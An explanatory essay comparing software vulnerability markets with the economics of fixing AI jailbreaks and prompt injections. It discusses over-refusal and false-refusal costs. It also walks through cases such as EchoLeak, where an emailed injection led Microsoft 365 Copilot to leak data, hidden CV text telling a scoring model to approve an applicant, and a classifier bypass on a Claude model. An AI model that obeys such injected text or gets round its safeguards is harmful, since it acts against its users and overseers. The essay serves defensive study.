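# The Economics of Fixing AI Jailbreaks, Compared with Software Vulnerability Markets

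## Software vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that lets an attacker read private data, make unauthorized changes, or take a service offline. Over about thirty years, companies and governments have built institutions to deal with these weaknesses. Vendors pay outsiders who report them, public databases list them, and scoring systems rank them by severity.

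Developers of AI language models face two problems that look similar, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a user help its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model act against its user or operator. AI developers have begun to handle both with institutions borrowed from software security. Whether that makes sense depends on how those institutions work in practice for software, and one recent case shows most of their parts.

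### The life of one vulnerability

React is a free library that programmers use to build website interfaces. On 29 November 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in it through the bug bounty of Meta, which created React. A bug bounty is a vendor's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. React incorrectly decoded data sent to a server. An attacker could therefore make the server run code of their choice with one crafted web request and without logging in.

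*Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (React, 2025) gives the timeline. Meta's security researchers confirmed the report on 30 November. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was checking it with hosting companies and other open-source projects that build on React. On 3 December the team released the repaired versions and told the public. Telling the vendor first, and the public after a fix or a deadline, is called coordinated disclosure. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-55182 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier, but most people called it React2Shell.

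A patch protects a system only once it is installed. Each organisation running the affected versions had to update its servers, and those using a framework built on React, such as Next.js, needed a new version of the framework. Meanwhile, disclosure had shown attackers where to look. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to carry out an attack. The first real public one appeared about 30 hours after disclosure, according to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025).

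The public database GCVE records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those under active attack on 5 December. According to ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability crisis escalates* (2025), CISA then moved its patching deadline from late December to the 12th, by which time attackers had got into more than 50 organisations. *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution*, from the security firm Sophos, cites a scan that found over 165,000 vulnerable internet addresses on 8 December, five days after the fix came out. Researchers probing the patch found two more flaws, neither of which let an attacker run code, and React (2025) told people in a second notice to update again even if they had already done so.

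Davidson's report gave the vendor a head start on attackers. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that somebody maliciously exploited before a patch was public. Their team at Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. These counts include only known cases. In 2025, for the first time, the team attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, than to traditional state espionage groups. It attributed nine to financially motivated criminals.

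### How a model comes to refuse

Training a language model to predict text does not specifically teach it to refuse dangerous requests, so developers add refusal afterwards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's two-stage method. In the first stage, which is supervised, developers give a model risky prompts with the written safety policy attached, record its reasoning and answers, and discard the answers that a second "judge" model marks as unsafe. They then train on the remaining answers with the policy removed from the prompts, so that the model learns to follow the policy without seeing it. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many prompts and a scoring system rewards the answers the developer prefers. In the older form of this training, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly complied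 or refused.

Whether a model trained this way refuses a request depends a good deal on the wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, the same technical question about igniting fireworks material in two phrasings. It answered the neutral one in full and refused the one that sounded more like a plan. Safeguards can also make the opposite mistake, a false refusal, by blocking a harmless request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) give the example of a user asking where to shoot a good photo. They trace part of the problem to stock refusal sentences in training data, which push a model towards reacting to surface cues. When they trained only on the explanations for refusing, false refusals fell and safety stayed at about the same level.

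For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what it rewarded. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A helpful answer that clearly breaks the policy gets no reward because its safety score, *s*, is 0. A curt refusal is safe but gets little reward. A refusal that points to a legitimate alternative might score 1 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.5. In a comparison of otherwise matched models, Yuan and colleagues found that this training improved safety on requests with both innocent and harmful uses. The result is still a trained tendency that fails at some rate across an enormous range of inputs, whereas React's error was in a particular piece of code.

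Refusal training sometimes fails, so developers add safety classifiers, which are separate models or probes that screen a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and block what looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the design at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A probe that needs little compute screens every exchange. It forms a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes while producing text, and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. In training, the designers average the score over a run of consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), so that one odd word is not enough to flag a whole answer as harmful.

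Anything the probe flags goes to a more computationally intensive check, which combines the probe with a separately trained language model and scores the answer together with the question that prompted it. Because a flag from the probe only triggers this second check, the designers can make the probe more sensitive. When they ran the system silently alongside live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. The first generation of these classifiers had refused 0.38% and increased computing costs by 23%.

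### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's rules, and any eventual victim is usually someone outside the conversation. Jailbreaks vary widely in scope. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, though *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also uses "universal" for techniques that can work across unrelated domains.

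In a prompt injection, the user is typically the victim. For example, someone asks an assistant to sort their inbox, and one of the emails contains text from a stranger telling the assistant to send private files elsewhere. A classifier that looks for weapons chemistry helps little here, because sending a file is an ordinary request and is an attack only because it came from the stranger. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted in its November update that success rates for prompt injection had been falling, but sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time.

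### Hosted models and released weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send text to the model and get text back. A developer can therefore change a hosted model, or the classifiers around it, for all users at once.

The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is an unusually public example. Anthropic released the model on 9 June with classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon bypassed them and got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality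 in real time, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that users did not have to install. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

Central control makes it harder for outsiders to check a model's flaws. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that users of a hosted model cannot see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce the original problem after a fix. By contrast, a researcher can check a vendor's account of an old React flaw by downloading the old version of React.

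The position is close to the reverse for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that these models' safeguards are easier to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as a shared international problem for the same reason. A classifier is a separate program, so a person running the model on their own computer can leave it out.

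This might sound like unpatched software, but the motives differ. The owner of a vulnerable server wants the patch and is merely slow to install it. Somebody who uses an open-weight model to plan an attack prefers the old version and will keep it. (For prompt injection the software pattern returns, since the person running the model is the one at risk and has every reason to upgrade.)

### Who pays, and Anderson's argument

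The same cast of actors turns up on both sides, with different things at stake.

| Actor | Software vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks and prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Spends time and skill; gains a bounty, a reputation or a private sale | Much the same, with the model's developer as the main legitimate buyer |
| Vendor | Pays for checking reports, repairs and bounties; protects its name | Pays for retraining, classifiers and extra computing; loses some custom through false refusals |
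| User | Pays in time and downtime to install patches; suffers the breach if too slow | Installs nothing for a hosted model; puts up with false refusals; suffers directly from prompt injection |
| Attacker | Finds or buys an exploit; gains data, money or access | Spends attempts and skill; gains forbidden help, or control of someone else's assistant |
| Broker | Buys exploits from finders and resells them, often to governments or spyware firms | Could resell techniques, but one central fix may wipe out the stock |
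| Government | Warns the public and sets deadlines; may also keep flaws for spying | Tests models before release; can force one offline |

A single software flaw can earn its finder bounties from several companies. Davidson's collaborator, writing on sylvie.fyi, describes preparing to report React2Shell to many other companies that ran React and offered their own bounties, but waiting until the flaw was public and people had had time to patch. A jailbreak of one company's hosted model offers less opportunity to collect multiple bounties, unless it also works on competitors' models.

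In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity owes at least as much to bad incentives as to bad technology. His opening example was cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, the burden of proof fell on the bank in the United States but on the customer in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. Customers in those three countries found it almost impossible to prove the bank wrong, so the banks grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security and got better results. Anderson's general rule is to expect trouble when the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when protection fails.

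Anderson also suggests that a computer owner might pay $100 for software to protect their own machine but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals using it to flood Amazon with traffic. In another of his examples, an intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows can report it to protect its own citizens or keep quiet and spy on foreigners, and its staff will get more credit for the spying. Some people see the talk as the start of a discipline, but Anderson says in *Security Economics* that the story is more complex and gives much of the credit to his later work with the economist Hal Varian.

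If someone uses a jailbroken model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital bears the loss, but the model's developer is the one able to strengthen the safeguard, and the two may never have dealt with each other. This is closer to the case of the hijacked computers attacking Amazon than to that of the cash machines. Customers will not press the developer for stronger safeguards either, because a person choosing a chatbot gains almost nothing from its resistance to jailbreaks and is slightly worse off with every false refusal. Competition alone should therefore favour weaker safeguards.

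Prompt injection gives customers a reason to care about security, but they have trouble judging how secure a product is. Anderson illustrates the effect of this with the economist George Akerlof's used-car market. If half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and buyers cannot tell them apart, buyers will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on sale and the price falls to $1,000. A company comparing two AI assistants faces a similar problem if it cannot measure how well each resists injection.

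Developers still spend heavily on safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before Fable 5's launch. Reputation presumably explains some of this, and governments can now penalise developers directly, as the loss of Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July showed. This was an unusual form of liability, because an American bank paid for particular disputed withdrawals, whereas Anthropic lost access to its market over a jailbreak of disputed severity with no reported victim. The company said that several weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities, while the administration, according to CNAS, stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. The new classifier also burdens legitimate users by flagging more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

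The practical questions about fixing React2Shell have fairly clear answers. The team had a fix within two days of the report, it reached servers slowly and unevenly, and it was still blocking the original attack when the team issued its second notice. For jailbreaks, it is much less clear how large the total burden of a fix is once false refusals are included, how quickly the fix arrives, or how long it lasts against people who keep varying the attack. Bounties, disclosure deadlines, CVE numbers and severity scores developed around the way software fixes work, so they may not carry over to jailbreaks.

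## What counts as one flaw

A software vendor pays a bounty for one flaw, gets one CVE number for it and releases a patch that closes it. This only works if people can agree on what counts as one flaw, and for software they mostly can. Under MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older version of the official guidance for the CVE list, two bugs count separately if a programmer could write a fix for one that leaves the other in place, even if the vendor fixes them together. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, describes the same criterion.

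A discrete flaw, such as React2Shell, has a location, a definite test for its presence and a change that removes it. A distributional flaw is a tendency to fail over a large region of possible inputs. Testers measure it by a rate, such as the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works.

### Four tests

Four questions help classify a flaw. Can somebody locate it? Can people count it, meaning agree on whether two reports describe the same flaw? Can somebody show that a repair removed it? Can the vendor remove it without changing other behaviour?

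| | Buffer overflow | Universal jailbreak | Single lucky prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate | Yes, in particular lines of code | No | Only as a string of text |
| Count | Yes, by independent fixes | Only by judging which prompts share a technique | Yes, but every rewording adds one |
| Show absent | Yes, for that defect | No, only a low rate on the inputs tried | Yes, for that exact string |
| Remove cleanly | Usually | Rarely | Yes, for almost no benefit |

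A buffer overflow happens when a program copies data into a fixed block of memory without checking that it fits, so that the surplus overwrites whatever is stored next door. The repair is a length check. Ordinary users almost never send oversized data, so they notice nothing, and a reviewer can confirm from the code that no data reaches the copying step unchecked. (The program may still contain fifty other overflows.)

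A universal jailbreak fares badly on all four questions. The model's susceptibility comes from the same weights as the rest of its behavior. MITRE's criterion gives no clear count when two researchers submit different prompts built on one idea, because retraining against one prompt will probably make the other less effective by some unknown amount. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in July 2026, uses the technique as its unit. It also scores breadth, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability gets a zero for that score. This approach seems sensible, although someone still has to decide where one technique ends and another begins.

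Showing that a flaw is absent is harder still, because a tester can only try a sample of attacks. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million consecutive failures. Even then, the result would not cover other kinds of attempts, which an attacker is free to try. Anthropic's figure of over 99% of cases blocked by its repaired Fable 5 classifier is evidence from sampling, whereas the React team could point to changed code.

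A prompt that works only by luck is a useful case for checking the tests. Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails 199 times may work on the 200th. A developer can block that exact string without inconveniencing anyone, but this achieves almost nothing because an attacker can change a word. Cattell and colleagues make a similar point about spam filters. A vendor learns little from a report that one spam message got through, because everyone expects a filter to make some mistakes, but a report of an easily repeated way past the filter is useful. Developers should therefore pay for repeatable methods rather than single prompts, although methods are hard to count.

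People must also agree on whether a bypass reached anything harmful. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin. It calls a jailbreak "minor" if it unlocks only requests within this margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, and it classed the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks some specific dangerous behaviour. A buffer overflow doesn't require this judgement, because the program either wrote past the end of the block of memory or did not. Cattell and colleagues observe that machine learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states.

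### SQL injection and the missing boundary

SQL injection looks like an encouraging precedent because good engineering has made this whole class of attack rare. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, the database may execute part of that text. Each place in the code where this happens is a separate flaw, but parameterised queries prevent the whole class by design. They send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command and developers don't have to predict what attackers will write.

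In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous. A language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data because it receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. In one of David C's examples, a candidate's CV contains hidden text telling a system that scores job applications to approve it. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritize real instructions, but both methods impose a distinction that the technology itself does not make. Blocking known bad phrases helps little because an attacker can always rephrase.

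Security engineers have long called a privileged program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into acting for them. They can usually repair such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what a confused model can do. Under one rule that David C finds attractive, a model reading someone's text drops to that person's privileges, so an assistant reading a stranger's email cannot use tools that the stranger could not use. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the job may not suit a language model.

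David C, an experienced engineer, predicts that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way they can SQL injection. Designs that keep untrusted text away from powerful tools, including some David C cites, might supply part of the missing boundary.

SQL injection has a cure, but websites were slow to adopt it. People first described these attacks in the 1990s, and by David C's account they peaked around 2010, because few of the websites that had come to depend on SQL had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an essay for security practitioners, stresses that the industry reached the same conclusion about SQL injection, that it could shrink the problem but not always eliminate it. The comparison is fair, but the reasons differ. The owner of a website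 with an SQL injection flaw has neglected a repair that exists, so Anderson's remedy of putting the loss on whoever can prevent it would help. But an assistant's owner may already have done everything available to prevent prompt injection, in which case liability can only fund research or discourage the product.

### EchoLeak

A prompt injection can nonetheless receive a CVE number and a fix. The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct from the public record. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, found that an outsider could email an employee text that would later cause Copilot to send private data out of the company, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim reported the problem privately,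 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The advisory and the research came out on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence of real attacks.

Several safeguards had to fail in turn. A classifier built to recognise injected instructions let the email through, and the model followed the instructions in it. The ordinary controls on outgoing data then failed because the filter on external links, the handling of images, and the list of approved web addresses each had a gap.

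Those last gaps were discrete, meaning that an engineer could identify each one, write a test for it and close it. The classifier's failure to catch the email and the model's compliance with it were distributional, because another attacker could word the email differently and nobody can say how many wordings would work. The changes that Reddy and Gujral describe mostly concern what goes into and comes out of Copilot. Microsoft began stripping outside content of embedded images and the kind of link that had been missed. It also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts, though Copilot may then ignore a message that contains the answer to a user's question.

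Microsoft's stated policy fits this pattern. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails however the model behaves. The company assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to block the ways they could do damage. It compares this with the protections in ordinary software that stop memory errors from becoming usable exploits. It counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data. By that definition, much of what needs fixing is in the system around the model.

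EchoLeak fits somewhat awkwardly into the public vulnerability records. GCVE lists it as an information disclosure flaw in an exclusively hosted service, with no version number. GCVE classifies the weakness as injection in general, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish copy of the record, uses the narrower category of command injection. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

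EchoLeak may not count as one new flaw. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those attacks all combined access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. EchoLeak was another instance of an old flaw if flaws are counted by technique, but arguably several flaws if they are counted by independent fixes. Gruss of Aim Security told Fortune (2025) that the long-term fix would need a fundamental redesign.

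Flaws like these are still a small minority in the databases. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers checked them and found only 41 that an attacker could not exploit without a language model's participation. In 20 of those, software executed code or expressions that a model had written, and in most of the rest it ran a model's database queries or let a model operate tools. All 41 occur where ordinary code handles a model's output, so they have locations and patches. This is partly because the researchers选 drew on vulnerability databases, which seldom include flaws without patches.

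Even so, these flaws were harder to repair. The team tested 20 combinations of AI coding agent and model on them, and the first-attempt success rate averaged 10.8% lower than for conventional vulnerabilities. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the functionality tests. An agent could block the attack or keep the feature working, but often failed to do both, as the fourth test requires.

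### Diffuse flaws in ordinary software

Software also has flaws that do badly on the four tests. A side channel is a leak through something that a program does not treat as output, such as the time a calculation takes. An attacker may need thousands of measurements to recover a secret, so engineers describe the leak as a rate. A common remedy is to make quick calculations take as long as slow ones, which slows the program for every user. Weak configurations are also diffuse. When thousands of customers keep a default password, the code is working as written and the fault is spread across their installations. A vendor that tightens the default may break the setups of customers who relied on it.

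Security products that use machine learning faced the jailbreak problem before chatbots did. Cattell and colleagues describe two cases from 2019. Proofpoint's email filter revealed enough about its scoring for outsiders to copy the model. This flaw received a CVE number, and the mitigation was to release less information. Researchers also found a way past the malware detector of the security firm Cylance. CERT, a body that coordinates vulnerability reports, published a note about the bypass, but it did not receive a CVE number.

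### Whether jailbreaks can ever be patched away

Many people in the field think that jailbreaks are permanent. Anthropic, for one, says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to them. The usual argument is short:

1. People can phrase a harmful request in unlimited ways.
2. Every safeguard is finite.
3. Therefore some phrasing gets past every safeguard.

The premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion does not follow, because a finite rule can cover an infinite set. A rule against every message that contains a certain word blocks infinitely many messages, and a rule against all messages blocks every harmful one. The argument does hold for a plain list of banned items. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program when "dangerous" depends on what programs do. But a trained classifier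 is not a list, so extending the conclusion to classifiers requires two more premises, that the safeguard must let harmless requests through and that no finite procedure can separate them exactly from the harmful ones.

The most widely reported attempt at a proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, and appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. NIST's announcement interpreted it as showing that no AI system's rules can hold against every possible prompt, but the theorem is narrower. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, first shows that a policy must block infinitely many prompts. If there were a longest blocked prompt, somebody could add a harmless sentence to the start and get a longer prompt with the same effect.

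The main proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem due to Gregory Chaitin. Pick a number *n*, and for any blocked prompt *x* consider this statement:

*T*: every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.

Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so *T* is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose an automatic checker could verify a proof of *T* for one of them. A programmer could then write a program that searches all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. That program consists of a fixed part plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For large *n* the program is therefore much shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify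 *T*, even where *T* is true.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. The unprovable statements are about how far a prompt can be compressed, which a guardrail does not need to determine. By definition, the policy blocks the prompts used in the proof. A guardrail that refuses everything is a counterexample to the conclusion as worded. A companion theorem for models that accept only a limited length of text uses the same kind of statement and has the same gap.

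Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, if a model can produce any finite string, a perfect guard, meaning a program that stops all the forbidden outputs and nothing else, is possible exactly when some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Many policies have no such algorithm, including a ban on code that would perform a harmful action when run. Under these policies, a guard that prevents every jailbreak must also falsely refuse infinitely many permitted outputs.

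The impossibility result has acknowledged limits. Real models stop at some maximum length, and for outputs of bounded length a perfect guard exists in principle, though no general method constructs one. Infinitely many errors can also be extremely rare. For any fixed pattern of use and any tolerance, however small, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks a permitted output with a probability below that tolerance. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves another impossibility result, for one class of filters against prompt injection, and explicitly rejects the interpretation that defence is futile. That result does not cover changes to training or system design, or human review.

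None of these results shows how rare the surviving inputs are or how much it costs to find one. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for finding exploits, and says in NIST's announcement that defenders should aim to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

One could reply that nobody has shown ordinary software to be free of bugs either. Resilient Cyber points out that the industry accepted long ago that software would always have vulnerabilities and built systems to find, rank and repair them. The mathematics supports this reply, because the classic undecidability results were originally about programs. For example, Amer and colleagues cite an old proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is a virus.

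Still, engineers have proved particular programs correct, including the kernel of an operating system. Such a proof requires an exact statement of what the program must do, and nobody has one for "refuse harmful requests". Anthropic's draft rules for Fable 5 show how hard writing one would be. They include a category of high-risk work, such as developing exploits, that both attackers and professional testers do. Telling the two apart requires knowing who is asking and with what authority, which the text of the request may not reveal.

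Prompt injection can be blocked in a way that many jailbreaks cannot. Amer and colleagues show that a rule can be enforced exactly when it forbids actions on a definite list and a monitor sees every action and can stop it. Developers can make sending data to an unapproved address one of those actions. When someone asks for weapons instructions, the harm comes from delivering the text, so a monitor would have to judge the text itself.

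### A difference of degree

Discrete and distributional flaws therefore differ by degree, and engineers can sometimes make a flaw more discrete or more distributional by changing the system around it. The four tests also differ in economic importance. Location and counting mainly determine who gets a bounty and what goes into a database. Showing that a flaw is absent matters to buyers, who will not pay extra for security they cannot check. Whether a fix is worth making depends mostly on how much legitimate use it blocks and how much an attacker must spend to find a variant that still works.

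Amer and colleagues give a simple bound that helps here. Let α be the probability that a given use of the model is by an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the minimum loss when that happens. The expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ

Suppose one use in a million is an attack, attacks succeed 10% of the time, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected loss is then 10 cents per use. A new classifier that cuts the success rate to 1% saves 9 cents per use. If it also refuses one more harmless request in every hundred, and each refusal costs a user $2, it costs 2 cents per use, so the developer should deploy it. But if attackers find a rewording within a week and the success rate returns to 10%, the saving disappears, while the 2-cent cost remains until someone loosens the classifier. By contrast, a length check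 that repairs a buffer overflow costs legitimate users practically nothing, and the attacker has to find a different bug to get back in.

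## Whether finding flaws uses up the supply

An attacker who loses one flaw to a patch has to find another, and how long that takes depends on how many are left. A fix can therefore reduce attacks by removing a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have found and used, or by leaving noticeably fewer flaws, so that every later search takes longer. If it does neither, finding and publishing flaws mostly shows attackers what to try.

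Depletion is the drop in the number of remaining flaws as some are found and fixed. The rediscovery rate is the chance that, within a given time, someone else will independently find a flaw that one party has already found. The two are related because searchers are more likely to find the same flaw when fewer remain. Two people searching a program with ten flaws will often find the same one, but they rarely will if it has ten thousand, unless both are looking in the same place.

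### Rescorla's test

In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned whether looking for flaws was worthwhile. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* compares two ways a flaw can be discovered. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds it and the vendor announces a fix. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into machines whose owners have not yet patched, at a total cost *C*<sub>pub</sub>. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw first and exploits it privately for a while, at a cost *C*<sub>priv</sub>. Eventually somebody notices, the vendor announces a fix, and the same attacks on unpatched machines follow.

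A researcher who says nothing avoids both costs unless someone else finds the flaw. If the probability of that is *p*, publishing reduces the expected losses only when

*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

This condition is hard to meet, even though Rescorla made several assumptions that favour disclosure, such as treating every rediscoverer as an attacker. If private exploitation does as much damage as public exploitation, *p* has to be above one half.

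Rescorla could not measure *p* directly, so he inferred it from the rate at which people found flaws in a fixed release of a program. If finding flaws uses them up, the rate should fall as the release ages. A steady rate suggests a pool so large that any particular flaw will probably stay hidden. The data came from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. Rescorla first looked at four operating systems, Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no clear downward trend in any. He then grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities by the year they entered software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. Severe flaws were not depleted any faster than the others.

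Pooling all the flaws did produce a falling curve, but Rescorla warned that this exaggerates depletion because a recently released program cannot yet have old bugs. The fitted curve implies a half-life of about 2.8 years, though the paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another. Even if someone eventually finds every flaw, publishing now brings losses forward, and most people would rather suffer a given loss later. At discount rates of 3% to 12% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to cause losses 12% to 52% larger than discovery by a researcher for publishing to be worthwhile. Rescorla thought such a difference unlikely, partly because of a claim that attackers keep a flaw to themselves for only about a month on average.

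Rescorla's argument covers routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw. He exempted research into new classes of vulnerability and noted that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it.

### OpenBSD, and the problem of effort

ICAT was unreliable for this purpose because people who report a flaw often test only recent versions, so many old flaws appeared in the index as new. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter instead used source code to trace each flaw back to the release that introduced it. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first and keep a public record of every change. They reasoned that if they found no depletion there, they were unlikely to find it in less careful projects.

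The study covered seven and a half years and fifteen releases. Of 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already present in the first release studied. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. The expected rate of reports dropped from about one every 20 days to one every 42. Only one of seven statistical models fit the data acceptably. It estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 40 undiscovered.

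This is stronger evidence for depletion than Rescorla's is against it, but the depletion was slow. Half of the old flaws that people found had gone undiscovered for at least 2.6 years. Depletion also depended on stable code, and 61% of OpenBSD's lines at the end of the study were unchanged since the beginning. Estimates of how many flaws remain are also unreliable. A year earlier, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* had fitted two models to 39 flaws in the preceding release of OpenBSD, which gave estimated totals of 43 and 50. The later study used more sources, covered a longer period, and counted 87 flaws in code less than six months newer.

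Neither side could adjust for effort, because vulnerability databases do not record how many hours people spent searching. Reports may fall because few flaws remain or because people have stopped looking. For example, after the Heartbleed flaw of 2014 drew attention to OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a small number of known vulnerabilities may only mean that a project makes little effort to find them. Similarly, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software and to Apache Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

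Data covering a longer period still suggest that finding flaws depletes the supply. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. They estimated that the number of remaining flaws was falling in both. They also found that current developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors, so new releases partly replace the flaws that have been removed.

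### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla also assumed that people find flaws in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon soon objected, in a June 2004 mailing-list exchange, that long experience suggested the bugs one person finds correlate strongly with the bugs others find. Rescorla replied that how often people rediscover bugs was an open question that had received too little study.

Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credit several people with reporting the same flaw, and Ozment checked which of them had worked independently. Of 182 vulnerabilities with a credited reporter from 2002 to 2004, 14 (7.69%) had at least two independent reporters. In one case, three people separately reported the same flaw between 6 May and 7 July 2004, before Microsoft released the patch on 13 July. The 7.69% figure is probably an undercount, because it includes only rediscoveries that happened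 while Microsoft was preparing a patch and that Microsoft chose to credit.

Ozment also suggests why people searching independently find the same flaws. They use similar tools, and the security-critical part of a product may be small. Many people look for the same thing after hearing about a new class of flaw or a new kind of target, and the most obvious flaws in a new product come up in ordinary use.

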